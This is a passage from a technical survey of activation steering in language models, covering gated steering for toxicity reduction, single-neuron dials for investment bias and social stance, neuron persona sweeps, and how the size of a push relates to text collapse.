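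A scalar gate weakens or strengthens the whole vector at once. GAPS, by Fereidouni and colleagues, keeps the scalar gate from CAST or DSAS and adds a separate on-off switch for each coordinate of the hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + c\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big)\odot v.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ is fixed in advance and removes coordinates that don't reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. The statistical test for keeping a coordinate is strict, but a small difference can pass it if there is enough data. With the 5,000 examples per class in the toxicity experiment, a coordinate passes if its value is higher for a random toxic example than for a random non-toxic one more than about 54% of the time, or less than about 46% of the time.

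The mask $m^{\text{post}}$ is recomputed at each token. It models a coordinate's values in toxic and non-toxic text as two normal distributions and steers the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the toxic one. If the distributions have equal variances and means of 2 (toxic) and 0 (non-toxic), the coordinate is steered when its value is above 1. Neither mask needs gradient training, only averages, variances and rankings from the examples that are also used to compute the steering vector.

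Fereidouni and colleagues used the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as the DSAS experiment, but measured MMLU by the probability of the correct answer. In the table, toxicity is the percentage of 5,000 replies that a classifier labeled toxic. Concept removal is how often a steered model mentioned an everyday concept, such as clouds or churches, as a percentage of how often the unsteered model did.

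| Test | CAST | CAST with GAPS | DSAS | DSAS with GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-4B | 3.70 | 2.14 | 3.52 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.56 | 2.12 | 4.06 | 2.32 |
| Concept removal, Gemma-3-4B | 64.7 | 49.5 | 68.0 | 53.1 |
| Concept removal, Qwen3-1.7B | 66.8 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 59.2 |

GAPS improved on the scalar gate in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was on Gemma-3, where 0.48% of replies were toxic with GAPS, compared with 3.52% with the scalar gate and 6.52% without steering. The researchers had chosen the strictness of the first mask on this same test, but that can't explain the result, because all five settings they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%.

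The conditions were equal only in that every method had the same limits. On that test, DSAS alone reached a perplexity of 15.76, and DSAS with GAPS reached 16.54. Across the range of doses, however, the version with masks generally had equal or lower perplexity at the same toxicity.

This doesn't quite show that many gates are better than one at deciding *when* to steer. Switching coordinates off changes the direction of the push as well as its size, so GAPS in effect builds a new steering vector at every token. The second mask accounted for most of the gain. On the Gemma-3 test with DSAS, it reached 1.26% by itself, while the fixed mask reached 2.06%. That fits the idea that it matters which coordinates currently look toxic. However, the ablation has no random mask of the same size, so a weaker or sparser push might account for part of the gain.

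The table also provides a second comparison of CAST and DSAS, by a different group. With the same steering vector at a single layer, the two performed about equally, so the choice between a hard and a soft gate made little difference in these tests.

### Informed gates against random ones

Eshraghi and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether a gate's timing matters. They gave every gate the same steering vector, layer, dose and share of tokens to steer. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The vector combines the ten features that differ most between text with the behaviour and neutral text. They tested the gates on reducing toxicity and adding fear or sadness, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

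Their simplest informed gate, CFP, projects the hidden state onto the steering vector, with the sign chosen so that larger values mean closer to the desired behaviour. It steers the tokens with the lowest values. A second gate, CLABS, adds memory. Let $s_t$ be the same projection in standard deviations from its usual value. With the settings from the paper, CLABS computes

$$e_t = 0.75 - s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = 0.8\,\bar e_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t.$$

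The number $e_t$ is how far the current token falls short of a goal, and $\bar e_t$ is a leaky average of $e_t$ over roughly the last five tokens. The gate steers the token with probability $p_t$, clipped to between 0 and 1. The constant $p_0$ is set so that the gate steers a chosen share of tokens, such as 20% or 50%.

The other gates include a coin flip at each token and two rules based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. One rule steers when entropy is high and the other when it has just risen. Both rules come from a larger method that also uses a trained scorer and a search over several samples, so their results don't show how well the full method works.

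At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as the random gate or the entropy rules did with the same number of steered tokens. The entropy rules did worst when the budget was tight, evidently because uncertainty about the next token isn't a good guide to whether a text needs to become less toxic or more fearful. They are also at a slight disadvantage because this uncertainty isn't known until after the layer where steering happens, so they use the value from one step earlier. As the budget grows, all the gates steer mostly the same tokens and the differences disappear.

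On the two emotions, steering about half of the tokens with CLABS gave 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

The researchers also took CLABS apart. The table shows toxicity reduction on Gemma-2-2B when each version steers half of the tokens.

| Gate | Fall in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Coin flip | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent history only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
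| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The full gate has twice the effect of the coin flip. Three quarters of that gain comes from the current token, and history adds the remaining 0.03. Results vary by about 0.02 across only three runs, so the evidence that history helps is suggestive at best. Eshraghi and colleagues expect history to matter more on smaller budgets, where CLABS had its clearest lead.

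The memory term is small, so its modest effect is unsurprising. If one token falls short by one standard deviation after a run of tokens on target, its steering probability rises by 1.04. If the shortfall continues, the rise approaches 1.2, about 15% more. Since a change of one standard deviation is enough to take the probability from 0 to 1, CLABS behaves much like CFP with a slightly blurred threshold.

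This also limits what their stability proof covers. A gate that responds to the model's state, and then changes that state, could in principle swing back and forth. The proof rules this out for a simplified model in which a share $\phi$ of the current alignment carries over to the next token and each steered token adds an amount $k$. The average shortfall then settles at

$$e = \frac{N}{1 - \phi + k(1 + 0.2)},$$

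where $N$ depends on the goal and on $p_0$, and the 0.2 is the contribution of memory. With illustrative values of $\phi = 0.5$ and $k = 0.3$, memory reduces the remaining shortfall by about 7%. But the proof applies only while $p_t$ stays strictly between 0 and 1. If the alignments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no more than about 38% of tokens can meet that condition. Eshraghi and colleagues say themselves that the theory doesn't predict how the gates will rank at equal budgets.

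One weakness of their comparison is that an equal dose doesn't always move the hidden state equally far. After each push, they rescale the state to its original length and keep its projection onto the steering vector between 0 and 40. On Gemma's emotion tasks, where the dose was 30, a token with a projection of 5 moves up to 35, while a token already at 30 moves only to 40, ignoring the rescaling. The informed gates pick tokens with low projections, so some of their advantage may come from moving the state farther. This would be easy to check by measuring the movements.

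Better timing reduced the side effects of steering but didn't eliminate them. With the toxicity vector and half of the tokens steered, a judge model preferred Gemma's steered replies to its unsteered ones 57.1% of the time with CFP, 56.2% with CLABS and 50.1% with the coin flip. With the fear vector, the figures were 46.9%, 44.6% and 40.7%. CLABS kept the text more fluent than CFP with both vectors, but the judge didn't rate its answers as more helpful. Both models were base models, so the effect on chat models could be different.

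These results suggest that a well-chosen signal can beat a random gate. The tests of Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding didn't include a random gate as a control, but the results don't apply directly to that method because its signal is the disagreement between two models.

### Timing borrowed from a reasoning model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) describes a hybrid that uses reasoning vectors to steer a base model as it generates text, without changing the base model's weights. The hybrid steered only about 12% of tokens and recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the base model and a reasoning model on the maths tests GSM8K and MATH500. The 91% is the best result among several pairs of models, not a typical one.

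The signal for when to steer came from a classifier derived from the reasoning model, a much richer source than the gates above have. The 12% figure shows that a base model needs steering only occasionally, but not that a single weighted sum of its own hidden state could identify those moments. A test would be to train such a gate, have it also steer 12% of tokens with the same vectors, and compare the results with those from the original classifier and from choosing tokens at random.

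## Can one neuron already inside the model switch its behaviour?

The gates described so far are added to a model. Some researchers instead steer a model by raising or lowering the activation of one of its own MLP neurons.

### The sentiment neuron

The idea goes back to a network from just before the first transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained it to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon reviews. They used its internal state to sort other reviews into positive and negative. A threshold on just one of the 4,096 numbers in that state classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 reached 92.9%.

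To see whether this unit also affected writing, they held it at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. At +1 the network wrote recommendations from happy customers, and at −1 it wrote complaints. The evidence was a handful of sample reviews.

That network differed from present models in ways that made such a unit more likely. It was recurrent, with a single layer, so anything it retained about a review had to fit into the state it passed from one step to the next. The review's tone was useful to retain, and the sentiment unit stored it. A transformer's MLP neuron has no memory of its own. The model recomputes the neuron's activation at every token, and attention can look up the earlier text directly. The 2017 network was also trained only on product reviews, which differ mainly in subject and tone. A chat model is trained on far more kinds of text and has hundreds of thousands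 of neurons.

### A dial for investment advice

In *Your AI, On a Dial*, the researchers gave language models equal amounts of good and bad news about a company and asked whether to buy or sell its stock. The models could not answer "hold". With $B$ "buy" and $S$ "sell" decisions across 427 stocks, a model's overall leaning is

$$\pi = \frac{B-S}{B+S},$$

which runs from −1 (always sell) to +1 (always buy). Qwen3-8B started at +0.575, so it chose to buy 79% of the time.

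The search for a neuron began with gradients. For each neuron, the researchers calculated how much a tiny change in its activation would change the gap between the logits for "buy" and "sell". They added up the result over all token positions, averaged it over the stocks and took the absolute value:

$$G = \left|\,\frac{1}{427}\sum_{s}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial(z_{\text{buy}}-z_{\text{sell}})}{\partial a_{s,p}}\right|.$$

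Here $a_{s,p}$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$ in the prompt for stock $s$. The sum over positions fits the intervention, which adds the same constant $\Delta$ to the activation at every token. Because the absolute value comes last, a neuron that favours buying some stocks and selling others gets a low score.

Gradients predict only the effect of small changes, so the researchers then tried larger ones on the neurons that passed this screen. They used half of the stocks to find the $\Delta$ that would produce each of several target leanings, tested those values on the other half, and kept the neuron that came closest to the targets. For Qwen3 this was neuron 4099 in layer 23, with a typical error of 0.038. Three other neurons could also move the model's leaning across the full range from −1 to +1, with errors between 0.048 and 0.079.

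The table shows the dose that brought each model nearest to neutral.

| Model | Leaning before | Dose $\Delta$ | Leaning after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | −11.44 | −0.010 | 29.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.623 | −4.43 | −0.026 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +3.55 | +0.010 | 21.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | 0 | −0.029 | 0% |

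Gemma and Mistral started out neutral, but the dial worked on them too. Across a wider range of doses, four of the five models went from nearly always selling to nearly always buying, while DeepSeek moved only from −0.82 to +0.62. The doses are in raw activation units, so they aren't comparable between models.

On Qwen3, the share of "buy" decisions fell by 29 points while 29.6% of decisions changed, so nearly every change was from buy to sell. DeepSeek's share fell by only about 4 points at this dose, yet 21% of its decisions changed. Roughly 13% must have gone from buy to sell and 8% from sell to buy, so most of these changes cancelled out. DeepSeek reasons at length before it decides, and a small intervention can change where that reasoning leads.

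A model could also become neutral by responding less to the evidence. To test this, the researchers varied the evidence from entirely negative to entirely positive and fitted the curve $\pi(x) = \tanh(k(x-\delta))$. Here $x$ is the balance of evidence, $\delta$ is the balance at which the model buys and sells equally often, and $k$ is how sharply it responds. On Qwen3, $\delta$ moved from −0.346 to +0.019, while $k$ rose slightly from 1.81 to 1.98. Llama 4 showed a similar shift in $\delta$ and almost no change in $k$. Both models still responded to the evidence about as strongly as before, but it no longer took mostly negative evidence to make them buy and sell equally often.

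The researchers used the second half of the stocks to help choose the neuron, so it isn't a fully independent test set. They also refitted the final doses on all 427 stocks. This probably has little effect on the accuracy of the calibration, since each dose is one number fitted to about 8,500 decisions. A test with long documents was more independent, because its 100 firms weren't used to set its dose.

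In that test, the researchers compared the dial with a system instruction to take a negative view, after matching the two on short prompts. As they lengthened the prompt from 550 to 16,025 tokens by inserting unrelated earnings calls, the instruction lost its effect but the dial did not. This is partly because the dial acts at every token, while the instruction stays at the beginning and gets farther from the question. Repeating the instruction just before the question would make the comparison fairer.

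The dial also affected what Qwen3 looked for when searching an earnings call for evidence. The share of its queries that were for bad news was 88% higher than the unmodified model's, and the share of bad news in the passages it opened was 41% higher. But the dose that makes the model neutral evidently depends on the task, since here it was −34.42, three times the dose in the original test.

The side effects were small. The largest loss was 1.6 points on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and finance, at doses chosen for leanings of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. No loss was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Of the 105 comparisons, 14 compared Gemma or Mistral with itself, because the dose was zero. The researchers report no benchmark results for the stronger doses from the search and long-document tasks.

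The researchers also compared the dial with two standard ways of building a steering vector from differences between examples. All three methods gave smooth control on all five models, but the standard vectors caused significant losses in 4 and 2 of their 105 comparisons, which favours the dial. However, "one neuron" exaggerates how small the change is, because the dial still adds a whole vector to the residual stream.

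Three written prompts worked less reliably than the dial. In one, the researchers told each model about its measured bias. Mistral had almost none, so they told it that it was well calibrated, and it then chose "buy" every time. The comparison favours the dial, because they tuned its dose to bring the bias to zero but didn't tune the wording of the prompts.

The study has no control in which other neurons are pushed by the same amount. Still, general damage from a large push is unlikely to explain the effect, because pushing the neuron one way produces more buying and pushing it the other way produces more selling.

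### A dial for social distance

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, did include such controls. They wanted Qwen3.5-4B to play a character who texts like a "distant crush", sometimes warm and sometimes guarded. They first tried four neurons from an online catalogue, but none produced this style. One only made the model insert words such as "partner", and another made it bring up sleep.

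They then ran their own search. They wrote eight incoming messages with two replies each, one guarded and one eager. For "Can we meet again soon?", the guarded reply was noncommittal about next week and the eager one proposed tomorrow. They ran the model on every reply and recorded each neuron's average activation. A neuron's score was

$$q = \frac{|w|}{m}\cdot\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(a_i^{\text{guarded}} - a_i^{\text{eager}}\right),$$

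where $|w|$ is the length of the neuron's output vector and $m$ is the typical length of the residual stream after that layer. To apply a dose $d$, they added

$$\Delta = d\,\frac{m}{|w|}$$

to the neuron's activation at every token. A dose of 0.3 therefore adds a vector 30% as long as a typical residual vector, whichever neuron they push. The score $q$ uses the same units, so it is the dose that would reproduce the natural difference between guarded and eager replies.

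This score only suggests candidates. In earlier rounds, Chawla and Dhiman contrasted guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant, and the resulting neurons either did little or made the character sound like a help desk. After rewriting both kinds of reply in the character's voice, they found neuron 7515 in layer 9.

The final test used eight new social messages and one arithmetic question, with three replies to each. Three language models rated the replies from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without being told which condition each reply came from.

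| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Neuron 7515 had the largest effect by a wide margin. But the random neurons also made the replies more distant, and the strongest of them produced 38% to 48% of the increase from neuron 7515 at the same dose, depending on the rater. Some of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the model, whichever neuron is used. There were also only three random neurons, so even if neuron 7515 were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the four a quarter of the time.

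Chawla and Dhiman also changed the sign of the dose between turns of a conversation. The average distance was 3.05 to 3.43 on turns with a dose of +0.3 and 1.39 to 1.55 on turns with −0.3, which is close to the unsteered model's 1.52 to 1.65. The unsteered character was already enthusiastic, so the negative dose had little room to add warmth. The replies moved in the intended direction on 18 to 21 of 24 planned changes, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron on the same schedule.

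A human reviewer also compared replies without knowing which neuron had produced them. The reviewer judged many pairs about equally distant, but chose the reply from neuron 7515 whenever they noticed a difference. Chawla and Dhiman have individual records from only one reviewer, so this is a weak check on the model raters.

Pushing neuron 7515 sometimes made the character avoid the task. When asked for 9 times 6, the model answered correctly in all three trials without steering and in eight of nine with random pushes. With a dose of 0.3 on neuron 7515, only one of three replies had the answer. In other replies, the character dismissed the question, saying things like "Who cares about math". On ordinary assistant tasks without the character, the same dose barely changed the model's performance (3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.06). The neuron's effect thus depends on the prompt, and "distance"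 describes its effect on this character better than its effect on the model in general.

### Pushing every neuron in a model

The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons is pushed up and then down, one at a time. The pushes were scaled in the same way as Chawla and Dhiman's but began at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, about four times as strong as a dose of 0.3. If the reply was incoherent, pushes of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 were tried, and the catalogue keeps the coherent reply from the strongest push. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the replies into categories, and no human has checked its labels.

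Qwen3 claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies (3.9%). For instance, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic.

Many of these pushes were strong enough to make the model's reply incoherent. Including retries, the sweep needed 1,891,603 replies, an average of 2.1 for each neuron and direction. Each push was retried at most three times, so at least 38% of them must have produced an incoherent reply at the first strength. The results are also somewhat unstable. Grouping the prompts into different batches, which should affect only rounding errors, changed about a third of replies under strong pushes. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in all of the batch layouts.

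The creators applied the same recipe to other models, but the categories depend on how each model normally answers. Talkie, which was trained only on pre-1931 text, normally answers as a person of that time. An ordinary human identity therefore counts as normal for Talkie but as a persona for Qwen3, so a difference in their persona rates wouldn't show that one model is easier to change.

In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen made a separate catalogue for Talkie. His search concentrated on later layers, and in one round he had an AI system pick 42 discoveries for being surprising, specific and readable. He warns that samples chosen this way can't show how common personas are in the whole model. The Qwen3 sweep avoids this problem because it covers every neuron, but its 3.9% applies only to one question and one way of choosing the dose.

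### Why the winner of a search needs another test

A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons will nearly always find one that seems to produce the desired effect. Suppose someone tests 884,736 pushes on 20 prompts each, and the unmodified model gives the desired kind of reply half the time. If the replies are independent, a push that does nothing has about a one in a million chance of succeeding on all 20 prompts. But across the whole search, there is a 57% chance that at least one useless push succeeds on all 20.

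Researchers can guard against this kind of luck by testing the neuron on prompts that played no part in the search. On ten new prompts, the useless push would succeed about five times, and it would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. New prompts also give a better estimate of a real effect, because the winner of a large search usually did well partly by chance. The neuron and dose must be fixed before this test, because if a researcher keeps trying neurons until one passes, the new prompts become part of the search.

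A push can also pass a test on fresh prompts just because it is large. Almost any large disturbance might make a reply shorter or vaguer, and a judge may then rate it as more distant. Pushing other neurons by the same amount shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

The persona sweep also shows why a few random controls aren't enough. At a rate of 3.9%, there is an 89% chance that none of three random pushes produces a persona. A researcher who compared the "smallpox" neuron with three others would probably conclude that it was special, even though more than 34,000 other pushes also gave the model a new identity.

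Random neurons are especially easy to outperform if the search has picked neurons for their influence. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, ranks neurons by how much their activation differs between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the desired answer. After a prompt that called for "Austin", changing a single neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%. In another test, steering the top 100 neurons moved the logits by 11.06, while random neurons moved them by 0.05. Most neurons have little to do with any given sentence, so this 221-fold difference mainly confirms that gradients can find influential ones.

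A stronger control would repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. For the social dial, the control would randomly swap "guarded" and "eager" within the eight pairs, find the best neuron for the shuffled contrast, and test it at the same dose. That neuron's effect would show how large an effect the search can produce by chance.

### Small sets that hold an output in place

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how few units are enough to keep Gemma-2-2B's output the same when the prompt changes. The method first alters the prompt slightly in several ways and records the highest activation each unit reaches. It then goes through the units in order of their contribution to the next token, fixing each one at 6.5 times its recorded maximum. A unit stays in the set if fixing it makes the model more likely to produce the original token when the prompt changes. The search stops when the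 model still produces that token for at least 90% of the changes, and a last step removes any unneeded units.

On a set of film-review sentences, an average of 1.53 units kept the next token the same 91.9% of the time. On sentences stating facts, an average of 2.82 units kept it the same 92.6% of the time. Fixing the three units with the largest contributions, without checking whether they worked, kept it the same only 46% of the time on the film-review sentences and 48% on the factual ones.

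The units that Yu and colleagues call neurons come from Circuit Tracer, an interpretability tool that builds a replacement for parts of the model out of units trained to be easier to interpret. They are different from the MLP neurons that the two dials act on. Each is more likely to represent one thing, which should make small sets easier to find.

The scores above 90% are also less impressive than they look, since the search continues until it reaches 90%. And holding a unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded value may simply make the model output the token that unit favours, however the model normally uses the unit. Yu and colleagues warn that too large a multiplier would reduce the method to a study of one neuron's preferred output, and they chose 6.5 by searching for a good balance between accuracy and set size. The film-review sets average 1.53 units, so if none is empty, at least 47%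 of them contain just one unit, and the warning may well apply to those.

A test of language control gives better evidence, because its prompts differ from those used to find the units. Yu and colleagues applied the method to a few Chinese prompts to find units that kept the output in Chinese, then held those units fixed while Gemma completed English sentences. In this test, 89.4% of the completions were in Chinese, compared with 60.4% when the prompt asked for Chinese and 14.8% when the top units from Circuit Tracer were fixed instead. The completions were also more fluent than those from prompting, with a perplexity of 251 compared with 1,162. A perplexity of 251 is still high, but without a figure for Chinese that Gemma writes unprompted, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the intervention.

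*Your AI, On a Dial* also cites research in which an intervention on one neuron weakened a model's safety training.

### Does each neuron have one job?

Choosing a neuron would be easier if each one had a single, identifiable function. For years, most researchers thought looking for such functions was hopeless, because a typical neuron responds to many seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

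Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, now dispute this. Their paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are sparse (important on only a few inputs), that short descriptions capture what they do, and that their activity is predictable. The paper accompanies *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by co-author Nick Cammarata.

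Cammarata's essay includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". As reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs. The other 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

He argues that many neurons only seem to mix unrelated things. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now attributes to their shared V-shaped outline. Other neurons began with one pattern and came to respond to related ones. One neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

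In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model is the same, so the difference must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose, and some of its examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings. For example, the history of the neuron that goes from "iy" to "do it yourself" shows one job with an offshoot, but someone predicting its effect on a sentence may need to treat it as having two jobs. Nanda also doubts that anyone can ever know that a description of a neuron is complete, since the neuron might do something quite different in combination with others.

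For steering, what a neuron adds to the residual stream matters more than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that makes "John" more likely in two questions with little else in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

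*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and their effects on the output, and these neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. Trained classifiers were usually better than neurons at detecting harmful text. If this holds for other tasks, a model's own neurons may be more useful for steering than for deciding when to steer.

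Activating a neuron at every token overrides the context that normally determines when it turns on. The "John" neuron is useful to the model because it is inactive in most sentences. Even if we correctly described its normal role, we wouldn't know from that what happens when it is active in every sentence, possibly at levels it never reaches on its own.

A behaviour can also depend on many neurons, even when changing just one is enough to switch it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In the investment study, at least four neurons could each take Qwen3 from always selling to always buying, so removing any one of them might make little difference to the model's normal leaning.

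## How far can one neuron be pushed before the text collapses?

A push on a neuron has to be strong enough to change what the model writes but weak enough to leave the text readable, and for some neurons no push does both. Liu proposes predicting which neurons have a usable range, and where it ends, by comparing the push with the residual stream it is added to.

### The push against the stream

Call the residual stream $r$, the neuron's output vector $v$ and the amount added to its activation $t$. The push changes the stream from $r$ to $r + tv$. Its relative size is

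$$g = \frac{t\,|v|}{|r|} = \frac{t}{B}, \qquad B = \frac{|r|}{|v|}.$$

Liu calls $B$ the budget, meaning the push that makes the added vector as long as the stream. If $r$ has length 100 and $v$ has length 2, the budget is 50, so adding 15 to the neuron's activation is a push of 0.3 budgets.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and this holds for most neurons' output vectors and the stream. So $r$ and $tv$ form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side. The cosine of the angle between the new stream and $v$, which we can call the alignment, is

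$$\cos\theta = \frac{t|v|}{\sqrt{|r|^2 + t^2|v|^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by $|r|$. The new stream's alignment with the old one is $1/\sqrt{1+g^2}$.

| Push (budgets) | Rotation | Alignment with $v$ | Alignment with the old stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 56° | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The alignment can't exceed 1, so it rises more slowly as the push grows. Doubling the push from 1.5 to 3 budgets raises it only from 0.83 to 0.95.

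Liu describes a push by the resulting alignment between the stream and $v$, because later layers normalise the stream and so get the same input from $r$ as from $10r$. A push both lengthens the stream and turns it toward $v$, but only the turn remains after normalisation.

This is true of each layer's input, but the residual stream itself stays longer than it was before the push. At 1.5 budgets it is 1.8 times its original length, so whatever later layers add has a smaller relative effect. That factor is $\sqrt{1+g^2}$, which also depends only on $g$, so $g$ alone still describes the push.

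Liu measured the alignment in six models, and it matched the formula to two decimal places at every dose. This confirms the geometry but doesn't show how the push affects behaviour. A few neurons are exceptions because the stream already points partly along $v$. With a starting alignment of $c_0$, the formula becomes $(c_0+g)/\sqrt{1+2c_0g+g^2}$. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, the alignment started at 0.36, so a push of one budget would raise it to 0.82 instead of 0.71.

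Other researchers use similar units. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets each push as a fraction of the stream's length, because the same fixed push could be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. The social-stance dial's doses were also relative, so a dose of 0.3 there corresponds to about 0.3 budgets.

### Between the flip and the collapse

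Liu's condition for control is that the behaviour flips at a lower alignment than the one at which the text collapses. This is nearly true by definition if "control" means changing the behaviour while the text stays readable. Liu acknowledges this and makes a more substantive claim, that someone should be able to predict both points before pushing the neuron.

One harmless example of a usable range comes from neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B. Pushing it made the model answer English questions, such as "What is a computer?", in Chinese on all 12 prompts tested. The language switched at an alignment of 0.32 (about 0.34 budgets), and the text collapsed at 0.84 (about 1.55 budgets). Measured in budgets, the largest usable push was therefore more than four times the smallest.

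The flip point depends on how many tokens the model generates. At an alignment of 0.28, the switch came at the first token, but at 0.20 it took 96 tokens for half of the replies to switch. Near the collapse point, the model still wrote in Chinese but repeated itself, so a test that only checked for Chinese characters would have counted these replies as successes.

The other example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which turns addition into multiplication. Given "3+4=", the model writes "3 × 4 = 12". This begins at an alignment of about 0.3, and the text starts to break down at about 0.75. None of the 13 doses produced a product within the first six tokens, and larger doses didn't make it appear sooner. Liu suggests that the switch to multiplication develops as the model writes, although part of the delay occurs because the answer comes at the end of the equation.

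As a control, Liu pushed ten random neurons with similar budgets in each of the two layers. None changed the language or the operation. Because the sample is small, this result is compatible with up to 28% of neurons in a layer having the effect. But a general disturbance would be unlikely to cause a switch to Chinese or to multiplication, though it could cause a more distant tone.

Liu also stopped the push partway through the reply. The model mostly went back to addition, continuing to multiply in 8% to 33% of cases, but it kept writing in Chinese in 83% to 100%. The Chinese text already in the reply explains why the language persisted. When Liu gave the unmodified model a Chinese opening, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. A gate might therefore need to open only briefly to change the language, but would have to stay open to keep the model multiplying.

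Readable text isn't necessarily useful. Pushing neuron 3742 in layer 8 of Qwen3.5-2B to an alignment of about 0.6 made the model declare every simple sum "mathematically impossible". The replies were fluent, so this counts as control. Liu's experiments on refusals also suggest that a change in surface behaviour need not mean a change in content.

Some behaviours may have no single neuron that can produce them. Liu tested 1,200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and found none that turned prose answers into JSON, a structured data format. A second search scored 57,344 neurons by how much they favoured an opening bracket and tested the highest scorers. Many produced the bracket, but the most successful gave valid JSON on only one prompt in four. Another search of 1,200 neurons found none that reversed the order of a sorted list.

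### Where the text breaks down

Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of six models to find where the text collapses, and later tested two more models. Liu treated text as collapsed when fewer than 30% of its pairs of neighbouring words were distinct, which happens when a model keeps repeating itself. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, Liu counted distinct characters instead.

The participation ratio in the table is roughly the number of coordinates that carry most of the stream's length.

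| Model | Mean push at collapse (budgets) | Alignment at that push | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.82 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight averages are close, but individual neurons vary a lot. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is 29% of the mean, so if the collapse points follow a bell curve, about a third of neurons collapse below 1.0 or above 1.9 budgets.

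The Neuron Persona Library provides a rough outside check. At least 38% of its initial pushes, which were about 1.25 budgets, made Qwen3-8B incoherent. If we again assume a bell curve, Liu's mean and spread for the smaller Qwen3-4B imply that 39% of neurons would be past their collapse point at that dose. The two projects judged coherence differently, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the budget is a sensible unit.

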